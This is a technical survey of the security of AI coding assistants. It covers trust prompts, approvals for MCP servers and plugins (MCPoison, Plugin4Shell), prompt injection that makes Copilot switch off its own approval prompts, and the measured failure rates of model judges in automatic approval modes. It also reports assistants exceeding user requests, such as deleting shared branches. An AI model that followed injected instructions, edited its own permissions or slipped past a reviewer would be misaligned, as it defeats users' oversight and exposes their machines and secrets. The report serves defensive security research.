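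Adversa AI recommends that Claude Code ignore any setting inside the project that approves the project's own servers or tool calls. This has to include settings in the file meant for a developer's private preferences, because a repository can contain that file too. Adversa also wants a separate prompt for MCP servers that defaults to refusal, and one approval for each new server. It sees no legitimate reason to keep such approvals in a repository, but Donenfeld and Vanunu describe one. A new team member gets the database and GitHub tools without manual setup. Under Adversa's proposal, that person would have to approve each tool once, which seems a small inconvenience.

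An organisation's administrators can already turn off the project's approvals for all its developers through managed settings, which a project cannot override. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that the company hasn't often seen these settings configured securely, but he gave no numbers.

### Build servers

Many teams run coding assistants on build servers to review or test each proposed change automatically. Nobody is there to answer a trust prompt, so the harness needs a rule for what to do instead.

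According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, Gemini CLI used to trust the project folder on build servers without asking, and loaded its configuration and environment variables. A stranger who submitted a change could therefore include variables that led to code running on the server. Corgea lists the flaw at the maximum severity of 10. Since a fix in April 2026, Gemini CLI has required explicit trust on build servers too, even though this broke some existing workflows.

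The person who writes the workflow now grants that trust by setting a variable. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google advises teams whose workflows handle only changes from trusted collaborators to set the variable. It advises teams whose workflows handle changes from strangers to follow its hardening guidance first and then set the variable. In both cases, the team grants trust permanently, before anyone has seen the files. The fix improves on trust by default because it makes somebody responsible for the decision, but for strangers' changes the protection comes entirely from the hardening.

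Claude Code has a similar gap on build servers, according to Adversa AI. Anthropic's official GitHub integration starts Claude Code without a terminal, so the trust prompt never appears. The integration also switches on the project's MCP servers automatically. In a test on its own repository, Adversa submitted a change that defined a malicious server. Seconds after the workflow started, the server had sent out the build machine's environment variables, including a secret the researchers had planted.

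The test shows that the route works, but it doesn't measure how many real pipelines are open to it. Teams often restrict what an outside contributor's change can trigger. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* quotes GitHub's guidance that workflows started by an outside contributor may need a maintainer's approval first. Adversa advises teams to run Claude Code only on branches whose changes someone has already reviewed, to keep production credentials off the machines that run it, and to require human review of any change to the MCP configuration.

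### The dispute over what acceptance means

Anthropic declined the TrustFall report. It regards the trust prompt as the security boundary and holds that a user who accepts a folder consents to everything in the project's configuration. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the user answered the prompt, while code that runs after the user accepts is working as designed. Anthropic gave Wiz much the same answer about GhostApproval. OpenAI and Google also treat acceptance as the boundary. In February 2026, the security company Mindgard sent all three companies reports about project files that change after the user has accepted the folder, and none treated the behaviour as a vulnerability.

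There is a good case for such a boundary. It gives researchers and vendors a test they can apply without arguing about each feature, and Anthropic has consistently fixed the flaws that fail it. Developers also routinely run strangers' code when they install a project's dependencies or run its tests, and a malicious MCP server adds little danger for someone who was about to do that anyway. More prompts could make matters worse. OpenAI warned Mindgard of approval fatigue if several tools each prompt again about the same project. Sonar, which likes the trust feature in Visual Studio Code, also thinks it can lead to "decision fatigue".

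Adversa AI objects that users don't know what they are agreeing to, though it says it does not contest where Anthropic has drawn the trust boundary. It argues that a reasonable person takes "trust this folder" to be about the code inside the folder, not about programs that can read everything else on the machine. It also points out that the mode that skips permission checks has a red warning, while MCP servers get no warning of their own. That mode only lets the model use its tools without asking, whereas an MCP server runs whatever its author wrote. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different surfaces, and that extra protection on one doesn't mean a boundary is missing on the other.

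Refusal is often not a practical choice, either. According to Mindgard, an assistant whose user declines trust typically falls back to a limited read-only mode or doesn't work as expected. A developer who wants help with the project therefore has a strong reason to accept, however the prompt is worded, and the more the tool depends on trust, the more likely the developer is to accept automatically. Claude Code avoided this problem with an earlier option to trust a folder without its MCP servers, which let cautious users still get work done.

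The comparison with installing dependencies also has a limit. According to Help Net Security, the old convention among developers is to look at what's inside a project before running it. People may well open an assistant to check whether a project is safe. If the project's servers start as soon as they accept the prompt, its code runs before they can inspect it.

Anthropic's position is convincing as a rule about where responsibility starts, but its 2025 advisory weakens the claim that the prompt's wording is not a security matter. In that advisory, Anthropic accepted that a user who clicked yes had not agreed to something the prompt didn't explain. The position is weakest on build servers, where no user has accepted anything. Even if the workflow's author consented on everyone's behalf, that person had not seen the changes that strangers would submit later.

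### What would show whether users really decide

Both sides make assumptions about how people answer trust prompts. Adversa AI writes that developers click through them "dozens of times a week", and Anthropic's argument depends on users making a decision when they click. Neither Adversa nor Mindgard measured what users do, and the vendor responses they report include no measurements either.

The overall acceptance rate would tell us little about how careful developers are, because accepting is almost always the right choice. Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 folders that developers open are malicious. Developers who refuse only the malicious ones would accept 99.8 per cent of folders, while those who press Enter without reading would accept 100 per cent.

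The useful measure is the difference between people's acceptance rates for harmless and suspicious projects. An experiment could give developers an ordinary task in an unfamiliar repository, with a harmless marker program in place of a malicious server. Some repositories would have visible warning signs, such as an unknown author and a server unrelated to the project's purpose. The researchers could randomly vary the prompt, using Claude Code's short question, the older text with three choices, a list of servers with their commands, and versions of each with refusal already selected. Afterwards, they would ask the developers what they thought they had allowed.

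If people who see the short question refuse the suspicious projects much more often than the harmless ones, and can say roughly what they agreed to, the vendors are right to treat acceptance as consent. If they do so only with the longer texts, Adversa's changes to the prompt are worth making. If no wording makes much difference, the vendors can't rely on the prompt for consent, and a project's servers would have to stay off or run with fewer privileges even after the user accepts.

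To test whether the answer is automatic, researchers would have to follow the people who refuse. If most of them reopen the folder a few minutes later and accept it without having inspected anything, they accepted it to regain the features they lost by refusing. Vendors could collect some of this evidence from their own products, with users' permission. They don't know which folders are malicious, but they could compare users' answers for repositories they have written code in with their answers for repositories they have just cloned.

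## Does an approval still hold when the approved thing changes?

When a user permanently accepts a folder, a command or an MCP server, the harness stores the answer and looks it up next time instead of asking again. The stored record can identify what the user approved by a label (a server's name), a location (a folder's path or a repository's address) or a hash of the exact content. Project files change with every update, so an approval tied to a label or a location also covers versions the user has never seen.

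Claude Code's record of trusted folders holds paths, and OpenClaw's "allow always" stored the location of a program. Plugins, which are packages that add skills, hooks or MCP servers to an assistant, can have the same weakness. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plugins update without a fixed version or any check of their content, so a user who reinstalls one gets whatever is then on the repository's default branch. Red Hat has a similar concern about build servers, because a workflow that refers to a shared component by branch executes that branch's current contents on each run, often with deployment keys or cloud secrets within reach.

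### A helper that keeps its name

Suppose the project `shop` includes an MCP server for searching its documentation. The server's entry in the project configuration contains its name, `docs-search`, and its start command, `node tools/search.js`, which runs a JavaScript file in the project. Ana, a developer, reads the entry and the file, finds nothing wrong and approves the server. Later, an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account commits a change, and Ana's next update brings it to her machine. The attacker can replace the command in the entry, rewrite `search.js`, or alter a library that `search.js` loads, all without changing the server's name.

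Whether the harness asks Ana again depends on what it recorded when she approved the server:

| What the record holds | New command in the entry | New content in `search.js` | New content in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server's name | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| The full text of the entry | Asks again | Runs | Runs |
| The entry and the content of `search.js` | Asks again | Asks again | Runs |
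| The entry and the content of every file the server loads | Asks again | Asks again | Asks again |

The harness doesn't have to keep copies of the files. It can store a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's content that in practice changes whenever the content does. If *c* is the content that Ana approved and *c′* is the content at the next start, the harness starts the server without asking only if

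h(*c′*) = h(*c*).

It must then run the same copy that it hashed, to avoid another check-then-use race.

Even the strictest record in the table misses some changes. Some MCP servers download code after they start, and some start commands use a package runner that fetches the newest release each time. Other servers run remotely, so the harness has no files to hash.

### MCPoison

Until July 2025, Cursor tied a user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found this flaw at Check Point, named it MCPoison and describe it in *CVE-2025-54136*. Cursor asked for approval when it first came across a server in a project, and afterwards ran whatever command the entry with that name contained. In the researchers' test, the user approved a harmless command, which they then replaced with one that gave them remote access to the machine. Cursor ran the new command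 without a prompt, and again every time the user reopened the project.

According to Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker can change the configuration in a shared repository or edit it on the victim's machine. The CVE text on the vulnerability tracker Intruder adds that the first route requires write access to a branch the victim uses. A stranger doesn't have that access to a company's private project, but they can publish a useful project of their own, wait until people have cloned it and approved its server, and then change the command.

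Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. Any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. This moves Cursor from the first row of the table to at least the second. The tests covered changes to the configuration, so they don't show whether Cursor would notice a rewritten `search.js`.

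Cursor treated a change after approval as a vulnerability, but the three vendors that received Mindgard's reports did not. The approvals differed in scope, because Cursor's users had approved one named server, while the other vendors' users had trusted a whole folder.

### Plugin4Shell

A plugin marketplace, a catalogue that lists where to fetch each plugin, can already record exact content by pinning a plugin to one commit. A commit is a snapshot of the repository that Git identifies by a 40-character hash. After someone reviews that snapshot, every assistant should install only that snapshot. This comes close to the last row of the table, because the hash covers every file in the snapshot.

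In September 2026 the security company AIR published *Plugin4Shell*, which describes a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI use these pins. All four requested the pinned commit from Git but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make Git supply different code, and the assistant would install that code as though it were the reviewed version.

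Constantin (2026) describes the fix in *Plugin4Shell* as a single line of code. After fetching the plugin, the harness checks which commit is actually in the folder and stops unless it matches the pin. The assistant has to do this because a marketplace only publishes the pin and doesn't control what Git delivers to the user's machine.

According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, the flaw affects installed plugins as well as new ones. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moves its pin to a newer version, the assistant fetches the plugin again, and an attacker's code can arrive without the user doing anything, which is why AIR calls the attack "zero-click". The attacker still needs control of the plugin's repository. For Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attacker also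 needs a hosting service that allows the attack. GitHub blocks it, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers do not. Gemini CLI has the same flaw through a separate mechanism.

AIR cites its earlier research to argue that attackers can realistically get control of a repository. A plugin it built as a test spread to more than 26,000 agents before it went out of circulation. In another study, AIR found 925 skills in active use that hijackers had taken over from the original maintainers. Those skills had reached 134,000 agents. AIR says the whole chain is "proven end to end", but these are separate studies, and their totals don't show how many people an attack through Plugin4Shell would reach. AIR also sells products that it says protected its customers. However, OpenAI's public changelog records the missing check, so the technical finding doesn't depend on AIR's word alone.

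Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September 2026 and published the results on 6 October:

| Product | Patch status | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check; AIR verified it on 12 August |
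| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry describes such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that the product is deprecated |

GitHub responded that its platform already prevents the attack, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. If both are right, a Copilot user can rely on a pin only when the plugin's host blocks the attack. According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation describes pinned plugins as immune to later changes in the repository's branches, without mentioning this condition.

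Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, which doesn't use this pinning system. The move avoids the flaw, but a product without pins needs another way to tie an approval to content.

Digital Matters found no CVE or vendor advisory for Plugin4Shell. A team that uses CVE lists and release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to hurry to install Claude Code 2.1.179.

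### When the assistant edits its own permissions

An assistant that can write to the files that hold its permissions can also change what the user approved. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes this flaw in VS Code (CVE-2025-53773). Copilot could create and edit workspace files without asking, and it wrote the changes to disk immediately. One project setting could turn off all of Copilot's approval prompts. A hidden instruction in a source file or web page could therefore get Copilot to change that setting and then run commands on the developer's machine.

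Every check in this sequence can work as designed:

1. The model asks to edit a file. The path check finds that the file is inside the workspace, so the edit goes ahead.
2. The harness loads the new settings from that file.
3. The model proposes a command. The command gate parses it correctly and applies its rules, which now allow everything.

If the gate's rules come from a file the model can edit, the model can control what the gate allows. Permission to edit project files then includes every permission those files can grant.

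Files that start programs raise the same problem. Embrace The Red found that Copilot could also write the editor's task definitions and add MCP servers. An edit to one of these files works like a command that runs later, but it only has to pass the looser check for edits.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft already knew about it and released a fix in August. The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists Visual Studio 2022 before version 17.14.12 as affected, but Embrace The Red demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a different program. The first fix may have been incomplete. In a November 2025 post that Intruder reproduces, a researcher claimed to have bypassed it and said that Microsoft had since released another fix (CVE-2025-64660).

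Cursor had two flaws of this kind. Before version 1.3.9, it asked for approval to change an existing hidden settings file in the workspace, but not to create a new one. If a project had no such file, a hidden instruction could make the model create one with contents the attacker chose. CVE-2025-54135 concerned the file that lists MCP servers, and CVE-2025-54130 concerned the editor's own settings. According to the security company Tenable, Aim Security disclosed CVE-2025-54135 on 1 August 2025, its severity is 8.5 out of 10, and nobody had exploited it before it was disclosed.

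Cursor's check protected files that already existed, but it should have protected the paths where the editor looks for them. A sound rule covers creating, replacing and renaming a file at any of those paths, whether or not a file is already there.

### The cost of the two repairs

To fix these flaws, the harness should bind each approval to content it has verified and keep the files that grant permissions or start programs out of the assistant's reach. Both measures are needed. If the model can write to the approval records, it can add an approval for its own new content, with the correct hash. If the harness protects only the permission files, an attacker with repository access can still rewrite `search.js` through an ordinary commit.

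Binding approvals to content leads to more prompts. Suppose Ana's team uses five local MCP servers. Each server's entry changes twice a year, and at least one file it loads changes every week. If the approval record holds only the entries, Ana sees 10 repeat prompts a year. If it holds the content of every file, she sees about 260, nearly all for routine updates.

Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, thinks people already accept trust prompts automatically. "Everyone just hits 'Trust'", he says in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). This is his impression, not a measurement, but 260 routine prompts a year would do little to encourage Ana to read each one.

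Some of these prompts are avoidable. Cursor's rule is simple and hard to bypass, but it triggers a prompt even when the only change is an added space that has no effect. A harness could instead compare the exact program, arguments and environment variables it is about to pass to the operating system with those the user approved. It could also show only what changed since the last approval, which is quicker to read than the whole entry.

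A team can also have one person review each new version and publish its hash for everyone, as marketplaces do when they pin plugins. Developers then see few or no prompts, but they have to wait for updates. A pinned plugin keeps its known vulnerabilities until someone reviews the version that fixes them.

Blocking edits to permission files makes the assistant less convenient. Developers ask assistants to add MCP servers and set up build tasks, and if the harness refuses these edits, developers have to make them by hand. The same files often contain harmless preferences, so blocking a whole file also blocks safe changes. For example, the VS Code settings file that Embrace The Red could use to turn off the prompts also controls the editor's colours.

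Embrace The Red would ideally have a person approve every file change before the assistant makes it. That would have stopped the Copilot attack if the user had noticed the changed setting, but it adds a prompt to every ordinary edit. Asking only about sensitive files would cause far fewer interruptions.

A vendor could also let project files tighten permissions but never loosen them, and keep every setting that grants permission in the user's own folder, outside all projects. Teams could still share prohibitions through the repository, but each developer would have to grant permissions once on their own machine, which is less convenient than receiving them when they clone the repository.

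The protection has to cover shell commands as well as the editing tools, and the list of protected files has to include those of competing products. Embrace The Red points out that developers often use several assistants in one project, where one assistant can add commands to another's allowlist or give it a new MCP server. A vendor that protects only its own settings folder doesn't prevent this, but protecting other assistants' folders means updating the list whenever a new assistant becomes popular.

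## Can a human reviewer or a second model catch what the checks miss?

When neither the allowlist nor the denylist settles a request, a cautious command gate escalates it to a person or a second model. Many of the repairs described so far depend on that reviewer. Continue's evaluator escalates any line that contains a variable, a tolerant path check escalates links that lead out of the workspace, and Cursor asks for approval again whenever an MCP entry changes. These repairs help only if the reviewer refuses the harmful requests.

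### What the 93 per cent figure measures

Critics of human review often cite the figure that users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. It comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from early 2026 about a mode in which a model answers the prompts instead of the user. Anthropic presents the figure as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts after seeing too many. The post does not give a time period, a number of users or a breakdown by type of request. Chen and Lin infer from the figure that users approve almost anything without thinking, and therefore that a command on neither list might as well be on the allowlist.

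The 93 per cent approval rate alone isn't evidence of fatigue, because nearly all requests are harmless. We can learn little from an overall acceptance rate for trust prompts for the same reason. The 93 per cent would be evidence of fatigue only if some of the approved requests were harmful, and Anthropic's post doesn't report how many were. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex doesn't tire, yet it approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

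In August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) raised the figure to 97 per cent and reported that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes this to mean that people examine plans more closely than commands. That may be true, but a developer can also reject a plan because it is a poor way to build the feature, so the gap doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

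Other evidence suggests that many users want to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how assistants handle files, links 105 of 290 user reports to problems with user review. In 80 of those 105, users had let the assistant run every action without asking.

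Users may avoid prompts for reasons other than carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily because they trust the assistant more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the assistant more often. Some of them may have moved from checking each command to watching the work as a whole.

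### A test with planted commands

To measure how often people approve harmful requests, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

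People refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that auto mode allowed. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones either reviewer would have refused.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93 per cent figure. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like fatigue, but even early on, they approved roughly five in six, so fewer prompts would not be enough to make their review reliable.

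The testers had less to lose than a developer at work, because neither the code nor the machine was theirs. People protecting their own credentials might do better. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during sessions, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who did not. Another limitation is that Anthropic published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default.

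*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its example, one guard escalates five actions a day and another escalates 500. The second nominally provides more oversight, but by the 300th routine request its reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one as well. An unnecessary prompt therefore not only takes seconds to answer but also makes the reviewer less likely to read the next one properly.

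### How an automatic approval mode works

Automatic approval modes replace most of these prompts with a model judge, a second model that decides whether an action may run. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while runs without a user present still started in Manual mode.

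A request in auto mode goes through these stages:

1. Claude Code applies the permission rules and a fixed allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as file search. It sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, using the built-in list in which Chen and Lin found a gap.
2. It lets edits inside the project go ahead without consulting the judge, on the grounds that the user can review them later through version control.
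3. It sends everything else to the judge, including the remaining shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage considers the same input again, this time reasoning step by step, and its decision is final.
5. If the judge blocks the action, the main model receives the reason and can try a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

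The judge receives the user's messages and the main model's tool calls. The harness removes the main model's explanations so that they can't lead the judge to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker's text would usually arrive there. A separate filter scans those results and warns the main model about suspicious content.

The judge has to decide whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. More than 20 default rules describe dangerous actions, such as leaking data, disabling logs or bypassing a review. Authorisation is harder to judge. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the assistant to "clean up old branches", and it proposed deleting branches on the shared server. The user might have meant only the local ones, so the judge should block the deletion. If the user had named the branches on the server, the same command would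 have been fine. A fixed rule for the command would treat both cases the same way, which is the main argument for having a reviewer.

With Codex's Auto-review, most actions run inside the sandbox without review, and only requests to go beyond it reach the judge. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The judge approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

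This design leaves far fewer decisions to get wrong, but the judge cannot catch harm that an action does inside the sandbox, such as deleting the project's own source files.

### Anthropic's published error rates

A judge can block a harmless action or allow a dangerous one. The first error usually costs one retry, whereas the second may destroy or leak something for good. Anthropic measured both on three test sets:

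| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the first stage flagged correctly. Without it, auto mode would interrupt about one harmless action in 12, bringing back much of the friction it was meant to remove.

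Anthropic calls the 17 per cent "the honest number" because the actions came from real sessions. That is about nine of the 52 actions, a sample too small for a precise estimate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. If subtler ones escaped notice, the true miss rate could be higher.

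In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the assistant to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the judge's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. It advises against replacing careful review of important infrastructure with auto mode. The later study with paid testers suggests that careful reviewers may be rare, but that doesn't make the advice wrong for them.

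### Later and independent tests

In August, Anthropic published further results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the judge, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The judge's overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These attacks were designed to defeat the judge, so the rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 17 per cent.

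Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But when the same test ran without permission checks, on average only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the latest Claude models. The main models resisted almost every attack by themselves, so the judge had little to catch. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded in the unrestricted mode and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. Codex's unrestricted mode also has no sandbox, so the judge may not account for the whole reduction. The programmer Willison (2026) writes that he would love to believe Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation.

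Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have picked different modes for different kinds of work.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's Auto-review correctly rejected 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which the assistant exceeded its task and 99.3 per cent of artificial prompt-injection cases. The second figure falls to 90.2 per cent when destructive deletion and data tampering are included, mainly, they say, because Auto-review rated the missed cases as not serious enough. OpenAI's own testers also managed to mislead Auto-review, and Trębacz and colleagues say it should not be treated as a guarantee of security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and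 OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that in July 2026 the AI Now Institute showed that misleading text in a project could make automatic review in both Claude Code and Codex accept a harmful action.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from April, found a far worse miss rate for auto mode when requests left the intended target or scope unclear. Across 128 such scenarios from system administration, 81 per cent of the dangerous actions got through, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of them were file edits inside the project, which never reach the judge. The 81 per cent therefore describes the whole mode under difficult conditions, while Anthropic's 17 per cent is for actions it had selected as dangerous in ordinary use. For a user, it hardly matters whether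 the judge approved a harmful edit or never received it, because the damage is the same.

### A controlled comparison

Li compared several gates on the same tasks. Ten models, from small ones to leading commercial ones, each attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones, four of which were designed to require unusual shell syntax. The judge was deepseek-v4.1-flash, running on a remote server. Nobody was available to approve commands, so any command that a gate escalated didn't run, and the model had to find another way.

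| Gate | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's rules | 56 | 84 | 2 milliseconds |
| Model judge | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |

The judge stopped far more attacks than Roo Code's rules and interfered slightly less with ordinary work. Six seconds per task is a small delay when the task takes minutes. With only 90 attack runs, the judge's true failure rate on such tasks could plausibly be between 3 and 14 per cent. Li's own gate, ShellPlan, let no attack through, but only 74 of the harmless tasks finished under it.

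The comparison did not measure how well people would have done. It also used attacks that Li had prepared in advance, whereas an attacker who knew which judge was in use could rewrite a request until the judge accepted it.

### Judging a description of the action

People and model judges share a weakness: they usually judge the text of a command, not what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a clean rebuild. The assistant proposes `make clean && make`, which runs two sets of instructions from the project's build file. The first set deletes old build products in one project, but the source code and Git history in another. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will be deleted.

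To test how much this matters, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A good reviewer should block the harmful version and allow the safe one. They also built a reviewer called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project without network access, records the effects and gives a short report to a model judge. The harness keeps the result if the judge approves and otherwise restores the earlier state.

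| Reviewer and its evidence | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's judge, with conversation and command only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same judge, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same judge, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the effects, the judge could prevent harm only by blocking commands indiscriminately, including most of the harmless ones. Predicted effects reduced the harm further, but the judge still blocked harmless commands just as readily. It could distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones only when it was given the observed effects.

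For the auto mode figure, Wu and colleagues used gpt-5.6-luna as the judge and another company's model as the assistant, which isn't exactly the setup users get. But the choice of models can't explain the gap, because harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent when they replaced auto mode's judge with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the same models.

Auto mode's defence against prompt injection probably contributes to the problem. Its judge can examine a script that the assistant wrote during the session, because the contents appear in a tool call. If the script came with the project, the judge doesn't see its contents even after the assistant has read the file, because the harness removes tool results. Giving the judge those results would let it examine more of the code but would also expose it to the attacker's text. Caper's judge receives project text, with instructions not to obey it. Wu and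 colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could plant text meant for the judge, or write a tool that behaves well whenever it detects that it is running in the isolated copy. Neither of their test sets includes such an attacker.

These results are compatible with Li's, where a judge did well without seeing the commands' effects. Li's study mostly concerns harm that follows from a command's syntax and arguments, which a capable judge can work out by reading the line. Wu and colleagues deliberately put the harm where the line doesn't reveal it, and a real project can contain both kinds of harm.

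### What a prompt has to show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how products present approval requests and finds that most prompts show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format. The most informative formats, which display changed lines or lay out a plan, are used for file edits and whole tasks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives `python3 setup.py` as an example of a command that looks like a routine installation step, though approving it permits whatever the script contains.

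For review to be worthwhile, a prompt should describe the command's consequences. It should list the files the command will change or delete, with their canonical paths, since a file's name can mislead. It should also list any other programs the command will start, any addresses it will send data to and any secrets it will read. For the clean rebuild, "deletes the source folder and the Git history" would be far more useful than the command text. The harness can get this information by inspecting the scripts or, more reliably, by running the command in an isolated copy first.

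*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether an action can be undone, so that users don't treat all actions of one type as equally risky. Deleting a build folder and deleting uncommitted work may use the same command, but only the second needs much thought. The prompt should also explain how the action relates to what the user asked for, because most of the misses Anthropic examined involved misjudging that relationship.

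The evidence has to fit in a few lines, because a complete record of what one command does is too long to read. In one of Wu and colleagues' test sets, the typical record was 62.5 kilobytes, and Caper reduced it to a report of 0.9 kilobytes. The report also shows what was left out and whether the command finished, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake missing evidence for proof of safety.

The reviewer needs the information before the effects become permanent, because some effects, such as a password leaving the machine, cannot be undone. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the assistant a summary of its changes after each command and leaves it to undo the harmful ones. The assistant undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

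Better information doesn't help every reviewer equally. When Wu and colleagues gave the observed effects to a weaker judge, the share of harmless commands it blocked fell from 53.9 to 4.9 per cent, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 per cent. They did not test human reviewers. Repeating Anthropic's planted-command study with prompts that describe effects would show how much of the 86 per cent failure rate comes from the prompts and how much from the people reading them.

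## How much does an operating-system sandbox contain?

An operating-system sandbox lets a command start and blocks particular actions when the process attempts them. A person or model reviewing the command has to predict what it will do, such as whether `sort` will print a file or overwrite one, but the sandbox works without that prediction.

### Limits on a running process

A program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, contact a server or start another program. A sandbox attaches limits to the process, and the kernel checks each call against them.

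Suppose Ana's assistant runs `sort` in `/home/ana/shop` with an option that writes the sorted lines to `/home/ana/notes.txt`. A command gate that treats `sort` as read-only approves the command. But when `sort` tries to open `notes.txt` for writing, the kernel blocks it because the file is outside the workspace. Unusual quoting, a variable or a symbolic link would make no difference, since the kernel would still receive a request to write to that file. The kernel also finds the file and applies the limit in one operation, which prevents a check-then-use race.

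On macOS, the usual mechanism is Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. The harness starts the command with a profile that states what the process may read, write and connect to. On Linux, products combine several mechanisms:

- Bubblewrap starts a process in namespaces, which give it a private view of parts of the system. In that view, folders outside the workspace can be read-only or missing, and the network can lack any connection to the outside.
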